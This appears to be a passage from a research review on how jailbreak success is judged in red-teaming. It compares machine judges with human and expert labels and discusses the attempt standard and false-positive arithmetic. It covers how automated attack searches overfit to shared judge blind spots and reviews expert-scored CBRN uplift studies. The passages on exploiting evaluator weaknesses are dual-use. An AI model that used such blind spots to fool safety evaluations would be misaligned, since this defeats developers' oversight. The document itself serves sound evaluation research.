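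HarmBench's classifier did better still on its own test, matching human labels on 93.2% of about 600 answers, compared with 88.4% for a GPT-4 judge from an earlier study and 69.9% for a search for refusal phrases. Mazeika and colleagues tested it on awkward cases too, such as harmless paragraphs and harmful answers to a different request, and it was right about 96% of the time. They do not identify the labellers or describe their training.

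In *An Empirical Measurement of Jailbreaking Evaluators*, the most recent comparison, Yujie Mu tested six judges on two sets of answers that people had already labelled, JailbreakQR (400 answers) and JailMeter-Eva (330). Five of the judges work by prompting a general-purpose language model, and the sixth is the HarmBench classifier. Mu used the same model for all five so that differences in their results would come from the method, and chose an uncensored one because ordinary models sometimes refuse to judge harmful material.

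JADES was the best of the six. It splits a harmful request into weighted sub-questions and scores how well the answer deals with each. On JailbreakQR it agreed with the human labels 92.3% of the time and had a false positive rate of 5.8%. StrongREJECT agreed 89.5% of the time and the HarmBench classifier 88.3%.

JailMeter-Eva is harder because it contains no refusals. Only 73 of its 330 answers are successes, so a judge that answered "failure" every time would score 78%, and accuracy alone is a poor guide. For three of the judges, the accuracy and F1 scores (F1 combines false alarms and missed successes in one number) are enough to work out the underlying counts:

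| Judge | Accuracy | Successes found, of 73 | False alarms, of 257 failures | False positive rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| JADES | 95.2% | 67 | 10 | 3.9% |
| StrongREJECT | 93.0% | 65 | 15 | 5.8% |
| JailbreakBench | 85.5% | 55 | 30 | 11.7% |

The JailbreakBench judge, which gives a single overall verdict, scored 85.5%, but 30 of the 85 answers it flagged as successes were failures according to the human labels.

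Each dataset came from a team that had also designed one of the judges. Mu points out that a judge and its dataset may therefore share assumptions about what counts as success. JADES came from the same team as JailbreakQR, so its first place on that dataset may overstate how well it judges. Its first place on the other dataset is stronger evidence.

Three people labelled each answer in JailbreakQR, and their agreement was 0.823 on Krippendorff's alpha, which corrects for chance agreement. Mu gives no information about their training or about who labelled JailMeter-Eva.

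The better machine judges agree with people about as often as people agree with each other, at a tiny fraction of the cost. This is good evidence that they can judge harms an ordinary reader can recognise. But none of these studies reports using labellers trained in chemistry, biology or any other specialist field. If the labellers could not tell a working procedure from a broken one, matching their labels does not show that a machine can.

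### The attempt standard

HarmBench deals with this problem by not requiring the content to be correct. A test case succeeds if the target carried out the harmful behaviour or clearly tried to. Under this attempt standard, a program full of bugs can still count as a success. Other rules keep the standard from being too loose. Vague or very short answers do not count, nor do answers that only discuss the behaviour or are harmful in some unrelated way. A request for code succeeds only if the answer contains some code.

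Mazeika and colleagues chose this standard to test a model's safeguards separately from its abilities. For example, two models with no safeguards might both answer every chemical weapons request, though one knows chemistry well and the other knows almost none. If only correct answers counted, the second model would have a very low attack success rate and would look safe. Its developer might then release a more capable successor, also without safeguards, and find that it answers these requests correctly. Under the attempt standard both models fail, as they should, because neither has safeguards.

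HarmBench uses a stricter rule for copyright behaviours because an attempt is hard to define. A model that writes something in the style of a song may or may not be trying to reproduce it, so a separate program checks whether the answer contains the protected text. Success rates were lower under this rule, and they rose for the largest models. For the other behaviours, the team found no relation between size and robustness within a model family. Their explanation is that small models could not reproduce the text even when they did not refuse, so the stricter rule partly measured memory.

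The attempt standard is therefore the right choice for questions about safeguards, such as whether a new defence works, whether training has made a model more likely to refuse, or which of two models is easier to persuade to comply. It also suits harms that the text itself causes, such as harassment.

The attempt standard is the wrong choice for deciding how much a model would help someone build something harmful. To judge that, Wu and colleagues require an answer to be relevant to the harmful goal, factually correct, in a workable order and complete enough to use. They propose this in addition to tests of refusal and policy compliance. That seems right, so a safety report should not present a success rate under the attempt standard as a measure of danger.

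### How far earlier judges overstated success

The strongest early evidence against machine judges came from Souly and colleagues, who built StrongREJECT. They hired five labellers through LabelBox, a data-labelling company, to rate the answers that four models gave to 60 harmful questions under 17 attack methods. The labellers imagined wanting the harmful information and rated how much each answer would help them. The team took the median of the five ratings, rescaled it to run from 0 to 1, and compared it with the scores of nine machine judges.

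A search for refusal phrases overstated success by 0.48 on average, almost half the scale. Four judges that relied on prompting a language model overstated it by between 0.15 and 0.35, while OpenAI's moderation tool understated it by 0.16. For attacks against GPT-3.5 Turbo, the refusal-phrase search's ranking had a correlation of −0.39 with the human one, so the attacks it rated highly tended to be those that people thought poor.

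The two newest judges in the comparison, the HarmBench classifier and the main version of StrongREJECT, did much better. Each overstated success by only about 0.01, and their rankings of the attacks correlated with the human ranking at 0.82 and 0.85, respectively. A case against machine judges in general that cites this study would be incomplete without these results.

To choose StrongREJECT's two ratings, Souly and colleagues had a language model rate answers to 15 of their questions on ten qualities, which included "articulate", "comprehensive" and "useful" but not "correct". They then checked which qualities best predicted the scores they had given the answers themselves. "Specific" and "convincing" were most consistently the best predictors.

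An answer can be specific and convincing without being correct. A wrong temperature given to one decimal place is more specific than a correct but rough range. How convincing an answer is depends partly on the reader, and readers who know little about the subject are easier to convince.

The scoring instructions also require the judge to give the higher mark when it is unsure, which is reasonable for a cautious safety test. But a judge that lacks the knowledge to assess specialist content should be unsure most of the time, and under this rule it will then count attacks as successful because of its own ignorance.

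The human labellers, by contrast, had to consider correctness, since only a correct answer could get full marks. They had instructions to check factual claims with Google Search and look out for subtle errors. The machine's scores still closely matched theirs, probably because the team had chosen questions that an ordinary reader could check. On such questions, a language model also gets most of the facts right, and wrong answers often look vague or odd. This may not hold for advanced chemistry, and the study has no data on it because the labellers were not specialists, as far as the authors report.

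### The same attack at 96.0% and 2.7%

Two years later, the choice of judge could still decide the result. In *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks*, Nguyen, Menon and colleagues (2026) tested eight attack methods on three small open models, with 50 harmful requests per model, and scored the results in three ways. One method succeeded in 144 of 150 cases (96.0%) according to a search for refusal phrases, in 94 (62.7%) according to a trained classifier, and in four (2.7%) according to a language model following the StrongREJECT instructions. This method ranked first of the eight under the first two judges and last under the third.

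The team read one target's final answers to these attacks and found that 31 of the 50 merely restated the request. The simplest judge counted these as successes because they contained no refusal phrase.

Another attack method had no successes according to the trained classifier but 56 out of 150 (37.3%) according to the language model, so the results do not show that one judge is strict and the others are lenient. The judges also did not always assess the same text. When an attack produced several answers, the refusal-phrase search needed only one of them to pass, the classifier scored one that a separate scorer had picked, and the language model took the highest of its own scores. The percentages therefore reflect how answers were selected and scores combined, as well as the judges themselves.

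Nguyen and colleagues note that they had not checked the language-model judge against independent human labels, that some of the attacks had used that model during their search, and that they did not repeat the whole experiment to see how much the results vary. Someone read the answers and found that the 96.0% is badly inflated. The 2.7% is more plausible, but nobody has verified it.

Supporters of machine judges can fairly reply that searching for refusal phrases is a crude method that better judges have replaced. Mu's figures support them, as the gaps between modern judges are much smaller. But the trained classifier in this study did more than search for phrases, and it still counted 94 successes where the language model counted four.

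### Wrong content in apparent successes

Readers can easily spot an answer that just restates the request, but it is harder to spot one that addresses the request and gets the facts wrong. Several teams have tried to find out how common these incorrect answers are.

Mei, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *"Not Aligned" is Not "Malicious"*, argued that many apparent successes are hallucinations, meaning fluent text that is false, incoherent or beside the point. Their system, BabyBLUE, first applies the HarmBench classifier, then runs further checks on every answer that passes. These checks depend on the kind of request. BabyBLUE runs code in an isolated environment to see whether the code works. Answers to chemical and biological questions can't be run, so it compares them with reference material from volunteer experts. If no reference exists for a question, a language model judges the answer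 using its own knowledge.

The team then had two groups of human experts review 200 answers. The experts judged 110 of them to be failures. The HarmBench classifier had labelled 40 of these failures as successes, a false positive rate of 36%, while BabyBLUE had mislabelled 11, or 10%. Even with its extra checks, BabyBLUE found 68 of the 90 real successes, only two fewer than the classifier alone.

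A rate of 36% is far worse than anything in the table above, for two likely reasons. Half of the 200 answers came from BabyBLUE's own dataset, which Mei and colleagues designed to include cases where false content is hard to detect. The experts also judged whether an answer was actually harmful, while the HarmBench classifier looks for attempts, so some of its 40 "errors" were correct by its own standard. The paper does not give the experts' fields, so it is unclear how much of the review tested specialist knowledge.

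Nikolić, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *The Jailbreak Tax*, avoided using judges. They observed that even people need considerable expertise to judge the quality of harmful technical content. Using a language model as the judge raises the same problem, because someone has to establish that the model has that expertise. The researchers therefore made models refuse harmless mathematics and biology questions with known answers, used eight attacks to get past the refusals, and marked the results against the answer key.

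The "jailbreak tax" is the share of a model's normal accuracy that it loses under attack:

$$\text{tax}=\frac{\text{BaseUtil}-\text{JailUtil}}{\text{BaseUtil}}$$

BaseUtil is the share of questions the model gets right before anyone makes it refuse them, and JailUtil is the share it gets right among those it answers under attack. If a model normally gets 90% of the questions right but only 45% of those it answers under attack, the tax is 50%. Refusals don't affect the tax because JailUtil counts only the questions the model answers.

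On mathematics, the tax reached 92% for some attacks and was close to zero for others, even when both kinds got past the refusals about equally often. Two attacks can therefore have the same success rate under the attempt standard even if one returns mostly correct answers and the other mostly nonsense. Souly and colleagues had already found in their tests that the attacks best at preventing refusals also tended to damage answer quality the most, which helps explain why judges that looked only for refusals had overstated success so badly.

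These results suggested that inaccurate content is a partial safeguard, but this is less reassuring with strong models. *Jailbroken Frontier Models Retain Their Capabilities* (Zhu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) found an average capability loss of 33.1% for Anthropic's small model Haiku 4.5, but only 7.7% for its larger Opus 4.6 at maximum effort.

If an attack no longer makes a strong model's answers worse, the case for machine judges improves in one respect. The model's attempt at a harmful task is then roughly as good as its ordinary work in the same field, so the attempt standard becomes a better guide to danger. Its reliability depends on how often the model's ordinary answers in that field are right, which the developer can at least measure on harmless questions.

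Another option is to record attempts and errors separately. *How Real is Your Jailbreak?* (2026) proposes a class called "incorrect" for answers that try to help but are factually wrong or could not work in practice. Evaluators could then use one set of results to assess both safeguards and danger, though somebody would still have to decide which answers belong in the class.

### What a 5.8% false positive rate can do

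JADES has a false positive rate of 5.8% on JailbreakQR. Even a rate this low can inflate a study's results when real successes are rare. Suppose 50 of 1,000 answers would be useful to an attacker. The judge would wrongly flag 5.8% of the other 950, or about 55. Even if it also flagged all 50 useful answers, more than half of the roughly 105 flagged answers would be false alarms, and the measured success rate would be 10.5% when the true rate is 5%.

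Nguyen and colleagues give the general formula. If $\alpha$ is the true success rate, TPR the share of real successes that the judge catches, and FPR its false positive rate, then the reported rate is

$$P(J=1)=\mathrm{TPR}\cdot\alpha+\mathrm{FPR}\cdot(1-\alpha)$$

When half of the 1,000 answers are useful, the same judge raises only 29 false alarms alongside as many as 500 real finds, so the false alarms matter little. They become a problem when useful answers are rare, as one hopes they are for chemical weapons. A false positive rate that is acceptable for comparing attacks on a weak model can produce more false alarms than real finds on a well-defended one.

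The calculation assumes that the 5.8% rate from JailbreakQR also applies to the new answers. That is doubtful for specialist content, because the rate is based on general harms labelled by people whose training is unknown. If the true rate were the 36% that Mei and colleagues' experts found for the HarmBench classifier, there would be about 345 false alarms instead of 55.

The second illustration concerns repeated tries. Suppose a target gives ten useless answers to the same request, and a study counts the request as a success if the judge passes any of them. The chance of at least one false alarm is

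$$1-(1-0.058)^{10}\approx 0.45$$

or 45%. With 20 answers it is about 70%. Nguyen and colleagues make the same point with a much better judge, which errs on only 1% of useless answers. Given 50 chances per request, it would still count about 39.5% of requests as successes although not one of the answers was any use.

The 45% figure assumes that the judge's mistakes are independent, so that passing one useless answer makes it no more likely to pass the next. Real mistakes tend to cluster, so 45% is probably too high for a fixed batch of answers. If the ten answers were near-copies of each other, the judge would probably pass all of them or none, and the chance of a false alarm would be much closer to 5.8% than to 45%.

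### Why a search finds its judge's mistakes

The clustering does harm in an automated search because the batch is not fixed. The search builds new prompts from whatever the judge rates highly, and it cannot distinguish harmful answers from overrated ones. Once it finds an answer that the judge overrates, it will produce variations on the prompt behind it, and the judge is likely to overrate the answers to those in the same way. A judge that is right 94% of the time on a random sample of useless answers can therefore do much worse on the useless answers that a search has selected.

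Samvelyan and colleagues tested a version of Rainbow Teaming that kept whichever prompt's answer scored higher with Llama Guard, instead of comparing the two answers directly, as the standard version does. Its success rate was higher than the standard version's when measured by Llama Guard but lower when measured by GPT-4, and the team thought its prompts were worse. The search had overfitted to Llama Guard's scoring, and it soon reached the maximum score in most cells, which left little room to improve.

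Repeated sampling has a similar effect even when nothing adapts. Nguyen and colleagues sent each of their 50 requests to Llama 2 without any attack. With one answer per request, all three judges counted no successes. With 100 answers per request, the refusal-phrase search counted all 50 requests as successes, the trained classifier 80% and the language model 50%. One of the researchers read the answers and, by an informal and subjective standard, put the figure at about 42%. Much of the rise was therefore real, and a model that refuses once may well comply on a later try. The rest came from judging errors that accumulated over the repeated answers, most of them made by the refusal-phrase search, the crudest of the three judges.

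The usual precaution is to use one judge during the search and another for the final count. HarmBench supplies two classifiers and forbids optimising against the second. This is a good rule, and some earlier studies had broken it by using a single judge for both.

A second judge protects a study only to the extent that the two judges make different mistakes. On HarmBench's human-labelled answers, the first classifier made 51 errors and the second made 41, and 26 of these were the same. If the errors had been unrelated, the expected overlap would have been only three or four among about 600 answers, though Mazeika and colleagues considered the two classifiers distinct enough. The classifiers start from different base models, but the first was trained on half of the second's training examples, and GPT-4 labelled all of them, so both could easily have inherited a blind spot from GPT-4. A search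 that exploits such a blind spot will get past the second judge as well. For example, if neither judge can detect that a particular step in making a chemical weapon would fail, adding the second judge will not reveal the mistake.

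## The case for expert assessment of accuracy

When two machine judges share a blind spot, a third may well share it too, so many people who test models conclude that the final judge should be someone who has worked in the field. Bullwinkel and colleagues, writing from Microsoft's red team, hold this view but also see a use for machine judges. They report that the one in PyRIT, their free testing software, works well for simple tasks such as recognising hate speech or explicit sexual content. They trust it less on specialist content, and in several operations they asked specialists to assess material that neither the team nor a language model could evaluate.

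The team has run more than 80 operations, so its view deserves weight, but its paper gives no figures for how often the machine judge was wrong about specialist content. The team also doesn't think every model needs expert assessment. A small model probably has only rudimentary knowledge of CBRN and may not need testing for that risk at all.

Some reasons for preferring experts depend on the weaknesses of current machine judges and could disappear as models improve. Others apply to any judge who has only the text of an answer, including a human expert.

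### Wrong steps and missing steps

A laboratory procedure with one wrong step out of ten may produce nothing at all, whereas an encyclopedia article with one wrong fact out of ten is still fairly good. The wrong step looks just like the others to a reader from outside the field, so the most important skill in judging a procedure is finding the error that would make it fail.

Some benchmarks test this skill on ordinary biology. Krishna, Mehrabi and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Critical Risks of Amazon's Nova Premier*, ran two of them on what was then Amazon's most capable model. In the first, each of 108 questions describes a laboratory procedure with one planted error that would ruin it, and the model must pick the right correction from a list. Nova Premier did so 48% of the time. In the second, it had to find the mistakes and write the corrections itself, and it solved 23% of the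 problems. Yet it scored 84% on a multiple-choice test of hazardous biology. A judge with these abilities would recognise the topic and know the vocabulary but still pass many of the flawed procedures.

Such results date quickly. Amazon's previous model had scored 34% and 10% on the two tests, and newer models are much stronger. But the weakness remained in 2026. Judging specialist content mostly means telling workable approaches from unworkable ones, and *CB Threat Models*, a third-party summary of Anthropic's findings about its Mythos Preview model, reports that the model cannot do this well enough to replace a specialist.

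Missing steps are harder to notice than wrong ones, because every sentence in an incomplete answer may be true. Nemesys Insights, a consultancy that assesses national security risks, put 120 biology prompts to Nova Premier for Amazon's study, and three experts scored each response blind, from 0 to 10. The model refused 17% of the prompts and partly deflected another 18%. It answered the other 78 (65%) directly, including 44 that the experts thought it should definitely not have answered. The direct answers averaged 8.7 for accuracy but 6.6 for completeness.

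Under the attempt standard, those 44 answers would probably all count as successes, whatever they left out. Nemesys drew the narrower conclusion from the experts' scores that the model had shown an ability necessary but not sufficient for crossing Amazon's danger threshold in biology.

This doesn't permanently rule out machine judges, since a model that knew enough chemistry would find the wrong step in the written procedure. But a model that could reliably tell a working weapon procedure from a broken one would have much of the knowledge that worries the testers, so its owner would have to guard it closely. A developer testing its strongest model also has no stronger one of its own to use as the judge.

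### Agreement with specialists and with lay people

A judge may also make the same mistakes as the target. If both models learned the same wrong fact, the target will state it and the judge will accept it, even when instructed to read carefully. HarmBench's two classifiers shared many of their errors, so the problem is real, but those were errors about harm in general.

Szymanski, Ziems and colleagues (2024), in *Limitations of the LLM-as-a-Judge Approach for Evaluating LLM Outputs*, compared a machine judge, GPT-4, with specialists in two harmless fields. The specialists were ten registered dietitians and ten clinical psychologists, with an average of 9.6 and 15.2 years of experience respectively. Each expert read 25 questions from their own field, with one answer to each from GPT-4o and one from the older GPT-3.5 Turbo, then picked the better answer and gave a reason. GPT-4 did the same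 task. The team then repeated the exercise with ten lay people per field.

| Who agreed with whom on the better answer | Dietetics | Mental health |
|---|---|---|
| Two experts | 75% | 72% |
| Expert and GPT-4 | 64% | 60% |
| Expert and GPT-4 told to act as an expert | 68% | 64% |
| Lay person and GPT-4 | 80% | 80% |

Agreement of 60% is not much better than the 50% expected from a coin toss, and it is well below the rate at which the experts agreed with each other. The last row, which may matter most for red teaming, shows that GPT-4 agreed with lay people considerably more often than with specialists. If chemistry has a similar gap, a judge that agrees very well with ordinary labellers could agree with chemists much less often.

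The written reasons help explain the disagreement. The experts objected to misleading claims about nutrition, and one psychologist was appalled by an answer that gave a probable diagnosis from a couple of vague symptoms. GPT-4 often overlooked such problems. It tended to repeat details from the answer it preferred, while the experts drew on knowledge that was in neither answer.

Some of the disagreement was about clarity rather than accuracy. The experts liked short, plain answers that a client could follow, while GPT-4 tended to rate more detailed answers as clearer. On questions that asked which answer was more accurate, GPT-4 agreed with the psychologists 80% of the time and with the dietitians only 56%. Each percentage comes from only about ten questions, since the 50 detailed questions per field were spread over five topics, so a single changed verdict would move it by about 10 points.

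All three models came from OpenAI, so they could plausibly share mistakes. The study would have needed a judge from another company to show that shared mistakes caused the disagreement. GPT-4 is also an old model now. In *PRBench* (2025), which tests professional reasoning, machine judges applied a list of expert-written criteria, and most agreed with experts about as well as the experts agreed with each other.

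Current judges can make the same mistakes as the model they assess. Testers can reduce this risk by using a judge from a different developer or by giving the judge reference material. Human experts carry the same risk, since two chemists who learned from the same textbook can share an error.

### Checking an answer without trying it

In many technical fields, answers can be checked without relying on a judge's opinion. A programmer can run the code, and a teacher can look up the answer to a sum. The same is true in parts of chemistry. *The Amazon Nova Family of Models* (Amazon, 2025) describes tests by a research group at Carnegie Mellon University that included 1,810 automated prompts about standard hazard ratings, the numbers on the coloured diamond that warns firefighters about a container's contents. Those ratings are public, so a program can mark the answers.

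Chemical weapon synthesis has no public answer key, and publishing a complete one would be dangerous because it would serve as a set of instructions. A developer could commission a partial key from experts and keep it secret, which is roughly what supporters of expert-written rubrics propose. Without such a key, a machine judge has to rely on whatever relevant information its training covered.

Trying the procedure is not a realistic alternative. The 1993 Chemical Weapons Convention forbids its member states to develop or produce chemical weapons and requires them to make it a crime for anyone under their jurisdiction to do so. The treaty defines these weapons largely by purpose, so a toxic chemical falls outside the ban if its owner intends it for research, medicine, protection against chemical weapons or another permitted use, and if the type and quantity fit that use.

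The treaty therefore doesn't outlaw every experiment with a dangerous chemical. But a red team that followed a chatbot's instructions from beginning to end to see whether they produced a weapon would struggle to argue that this was a permitted purpose, and the work could kill the people doing it.

This argument applies to every judge who has only the text, including a professor of chemistry, who can't try the procedure either. But the professor has experience of similar, lawful chemistry, and so has a better idea of what usually goes wrong. The lack of an experiment is a reason to be less certain of any verdict, and only indirectly a reason to prefer a human one.

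Tacit knowledge gives experts a more direct advantage. Someone with years of laboratory experience may know that a step that seems sound on paper tends to fail in practice, but a model trained on text can learn this only if someone wrote it down.

It is unclear how long experts will keep that advantage, since AI systems can already supply some of this knowledge. Some experts also lack the relevant knowledge. Few chemists have made a chemical weapon, so most of those who judge an answer about making one are extrapolating from other work.

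The weakest argument for expert assessment is that models may refuse to grade this material. Ordinary chatbots may do so, which is why Yujie Mu used an uncensored model to compare judges. But a large developer can get around refusals. Bullwinkel and colleagues mention that PyRIT can use uncensored versions of models as powerful as GPT-4 to write attacks. Refusals are a bigger problem for outside researchers, who have to find an uncensored model that also knows the subject.

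### How developers use experts

Amazon divided the work much as Microsoft's team recommends. A program generated attacks for Amazon's general categories of harm, while outside specialists tested the models on CBRN. For biology, the consulting firm Deloitte asked the model 30 questions and judged each response for scientific accuracy and for how useful it would be to someone who meant harm. The evaluators then followed up on the questions that had drawn worrying replies, which a fixed test does not allow.

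Anthropic's decisions about its strongest models also depend heavily on experts. In 2026, Anthropic judged that its Mythos 5.1 model could meaningfully help someone with a basic technical background make a known chemical or biological weapon. It also judged, "with some uncertainty", that the model could not replace the rare experts an attacker would need to develop a new one.

According to a commentary on the model's safety report, *Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1*, Anthropic based the second judgement on how many hard-to-catch mistakes the model still made. The assessors mostly rated its biology at a level where it could do most steps but left narrow gaps. Only some rated it as a knowledgeable specialist, and none as a world-leading expert.

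Catching subtle mistakes takes very skilled people, and there are few of them. *Review of the CB Risk Determination in the Claude Mythos 5.1*, a critique of the decision, calculates that these evaluations may have involved fewer than ten experts, of whom only three gave feedback on chemical weapons. With so few, each person's view is a third of the expert evidence on that subject. The review also raises the concern that Anthropic asked no outside organisation to verify the conclusion.

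Chemistry has generally had less attention than biology. Anthropic has said that biological weapons were a major initial focus of its testing because the consequences could be so severe. Judging by the contents list of its report on Mythos Preview, the chemical evaluations take up about one page and the biological ones about nine.

OpenAI has used experts as participants. Gupta, Mohanty and colleagues (2026), in *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models*, list a 2024 study in which OpenAI compared 50 experts and 50 students on biological tasks, some with GPT-4 and the web and some with the web alone. It found at most a mild benefit from GPT-4, which was not statistically significant after correction. (Elsewhere the same paper describes OpenAI's and Anthropic's early evaluations as having no control groups. Its table is more specific, down to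 the statistical tests OpenAI used, and is probably the more reliable of the two.)

### Scoring a plan in stages

A single answer from a chatbot is rarely a whole plan, so the larger studies ask people to write plans, with or without a model's help, and have experts score them. Meta did this for *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024). Teams of two, with either no formal scientific training or a moderate amount, had six hours to write a fictional plan for a chemical or biological attack. The control teams could use the internet, and the others also had Llama 3 with web search, a library of relevant papers and the ability to run code.

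Experts in biology, chemistry and operational planning then scored each plan at four stages: acquisition, production, weaponisation and delivery. They rated scientific accuracy, detail, the chance of avoiding detection and the chance of success. Meta reconciled differences through a Delphi process, in which experts typically score alone, see the others' scores and can then revise their own. The scores showed no significant benefit from Llama 3, for chemical or biological plans or for either size of model.

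Meta's account is short and gives neither the number of teams nor the scores, so a reader can't tell how large a benefit the study could have missed. It also combined the stage scores into one overall score, which can be misleading. A plan works only if every stage works, so its chance of success is

$$P(\text{plan})=\prod_{i=1}^{k}P(S_i\mid S_1,\dots,S_{i-1})$$

where $S_i$ means that stage $i$ succeeds and each factor is the chance of success given that all the earlier stages went well. A plan with five stages at 70% each has about a 17% chance. A plan with four stages at 90% and one at 5% has about a 3% chance, even though its average stage, at 73%, looks slightly better. If Meta's pooled score was an average, a plan with one hopeless stage could have scored well.

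Another reason to use specialists is that no one person is likely to know the chemistry, engineering and police work that bear on different stages. A judge impressed by four good stages may not notice that the fifth is impossible.

### The Amazon and Nemesys study

The study that Gupta and colleagues ran for Amazon and Nemesys is far better documented. They invited more than 7,000 people, and 527 took part, divided among chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear scenarios. The paper calls the participants "red teams" in one place, but each team seems to have been one person. The group sizes in the results add up to 531, and the paper doesn't explain the difference. About a third of the participants wrote a plan and later revised it, so going by the group sizes, the experts had about 709 versions to score.

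For the chemical scenario, participants needed at least one completed college course in chemistry or a related subject, but could not have finished a degree in one. The researchers reasoned that complete beginners could not act on a model's guidance and that trained chemists would already be dangerous without it.

The participants worked in three groups:

- The control group planned for one day with an ordinary search engine.
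- The treatment group planned for one day with the model.
- The crossover group planned with a search engine on the first day and revised the plan with the model on the second.

The researchers could use these groups to measure two effects separately. They call the benefit of planning with the model from the start "generative" uplift, and the benefit of using it to improve an existing plan "revisionist" uplift.

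Technical and operational experts did the scoring. Technical experts needed a finished or nearly finished doctorate in the relevant science, specific expertise in such weapons or, for the radiological and nuclear scenarios, decades of technical work at a reactor. Operational experts needed a doctorate in the tactics of terrorists or organised criminals, substantial published research on the subject, or long experience (typically ten years or more) in the military, intelligence or law enforcement.

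The paper lists 46 technical experts, 12 of them for chemistry, and 32 operational experts. That makes 78, but its conclusion gives 67. This is probably because the 11 radiological and 11 nuclear experts were mostly the same people, as the paper suggests, and the lower total counts each person once.

The experts did not know which plans a model had helped with. Before they saw a plan, facilitators removed any remarks that gave the model's involvement away. (An expert might still have guessed from the style, since many people now recognise a chatbot's prose.)

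The technical experts used separate 11-point scales to score each stage for accuracy (whether the steps were correct) and completeness (whether anything necessary was missing). They also estimated each stage's chance of success as a percentage. The operational experts estimated how likely the authorities were to stop the plot at each stage and judged whether the non-scientific parts would work.

When scoring a stage, the experts had to assume that all the earlier ones had succeeded, so their estimates correspond to the factors in the formula above. They then rated the plan as a whole, which lets a single impossible stage lower the final estimate. They were instructed to mark a plan down for leaving out a crucial step, but not for using brief notes. They were also instructed not to supply missing details or explain what was wrong, which is sensible for safety because the scoring would otherwise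 have produced a collection of corrected plans.

At least two technical and two operational experts scored every plan. If two scores on an 11-point scale differed by 3 points or more, or two percentages differed by 30 percentage points or more, another expert joined as an adjudicator. The final score was the average of all the ratings, including the adjudicator's. How much averaging helps when experts disagree is a general question about expert judgement.

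### Expert-level instruction without material uplift

Experts rated the quality of the model's instruction on a four-point scale, from far short of expert level to beyond it, where "expert" meant someone with a doctorate who was experienced at teaching the subject to non-experts. The study separately tested whether the model gave "material uplift", meaning that plans written with it were clearly better than plans written with a search engine.

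An improvement counted as material uplift only if it was statistically significant after correction for multiple comparisons and was at least 10% of the scale, or about one point for accuracy and 10 percentage points for chance of success. It also had to appear both when people planned with the model from the start and when they used it to revise.

| Domain | Participants | Share rated expert level or above | Material uplift |
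|---|---|---|---|
| Chemical | 137 | 69% | No |
| Biological | 139 | 19% | No |
| Radiological | 120 | 68% | Yes |
| Nuclear | 135 | 26% | No |

(The paper is not consistent about whether the experts rated whole plans or conversations with the model, so the third column is best read as a share of the rated material. The model was an unreleased one. Amazon later gave it further training and updated its filters, and reports that on a retest it no longer exceeded the thresholds.)

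The chemical and radiological rows have almost the same share of expert-level material but opposite results for uplift. The expert-level rating therefore did not predict whether the model would materially improve people's plans.

This can happen because the rating measures the quality of the teaching, while uplift compares what people produced with the model and without it. Suppose, using invented numbers, that chemical plans averaged 6.0 for accuracy when written with a search engine and 6.5 when written with the model. Even if the model's explanations were superb throughout, that difference would be too small to count as uplift.

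Several things could explain such a result. The same information may have been available online, so that the model only saved some searching. The participants, some of whom had taken only one college course, may not have been able to turn good instruction into a better plan in a day. Or the hard parts of the task may have been ones where explanation doesn't help much. The study was not designed to separate these possibilities, which have different implications. If the participants' lack of skill was the obstacle, for instance, a more skilled user might have benefited more.

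The experts' other ratings suggest that good instruction did not lead to good plans. On average, the technical experts gave model-assisted chemical plans an 11% chance of getting as far as delivering a weapon, and the operational experts gave them 23%.

"No material uplift" is also a weaker claim than "no uplift". With about 45 people in each chemical group and a strict test, the study could easily have missed a modest benefit. The chemical plans showed no technical improvement, but revising with the model did improve them operationally, by an amount close to the threshold. Because nobody carried out a plan, all of these scores are predictions that people made from text alone. Gupta and colleagues accept this as unavoidable, since no one can permit a real attempt.

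The chemical result supports the claim that automated red teaming needs experts to assess accuracy, because a machine judge that checked only for compliance would have missed the difference between a 19% and a 69% share of expert-level material. But it also shows that even expert ratings of a model's answers may be a poor measure of whether the model makes anyone more dangerous. A machine judge that reproduced those ratings perfectly would have the same limitation.

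The study also shows how much work expert judgement takes. Four ratings for each of 709 plans come to at least 2,836 reviews, or about 42 for each of the 67 experts. In chemistry, the 12 technical experts had about 30 each. Szymanski and colleagues paid their dietitians and psychologists a $75 gift card for 25 comparisons, or $3 per comparison, but people who can assess a chemical weapons plan are much scarcer, and reading one takes longer. A single Rainbow Teaming archive can require 32,000 comparisons, so using such experts within the search itself is not feasible.

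Both teams therefore suggest dividing the work. Szymanski and colleagues would have machine judges eliminate the worst models early and keep the experts for the best ones. Gupta and colleagues propose that AI systems score plans first and experts then validate the scores, provided that someone has compared this combined process with a fully human one. The comparison matters because experts who see only the answers a machine passes on will never find the dangerous ones it filtered out, and experts who see the machine's score first may be inclined to agree with that score.

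## The case for expert-written rubrics applied by machines

Experts can also do most of their work before grading starts by writing a rubric for each question, which a machine then applies to every answer. A dozen chemists could write criteria for a few dozen questions, but they could never make the 32,000 comparisons that a single archive can require.

A good rubric makes the judge's job much easier by naming the steps to look for. A judge needs specialist knowledge to tell whether a procedure would work, but not to check whether it mentions a particular step. StrongREJECT's rubric lacks this advantage because it applies the same general criteria to every answer.

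### Writing the criteria and checking the machine

Suppose a repair technician writes a rubric for the question about the washing machine's drain pump, with one point for each item:

- The answer gives the part number of a pump that fits this machine (the rubric states the number).
- It has the owner unplug the machine first.
- It has the owner drain the water before disconnecting the pump.
- It identifies the panel that covers the pump.
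- It explains how to connect the new pump.
- It ends with a short test run to check for leaks.

The confident answer from earlier, with the wrong part number and the water drained too late, would score at most 4 out of 6. A judge that knows nothing about washing machines could work this out, because the technician's knowledge is now in the list.

Writing such lists for harder subjects takes a lot of time. Liu, Ho and colleagues at OpenAI had 173 scientists write the tasks and rubrics for *LifeSciBench* (2026), a set of 750 life-science research problems with an average of 25 criteria each. Each criterion had to cover one concrete point that a grader could settle from the answer alone. For *ProfBench* (Wang, Jung and colleagues, 2025), professionals in four fields spent 10 to 20 hours on each task, including writing the question and criteria and grading three answers. Reviewers marked 41.4%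 of the criteria as needing improvement at some stage.

Experts then grade a sample of answers using the same rubric as the machine. *LabCompiler* (2026), which deals with laboratory protocols, sampled 30% of each model's answers in each category. Two experts scored every sampled answer without knowing which model wrote it or what score the machine gave it.

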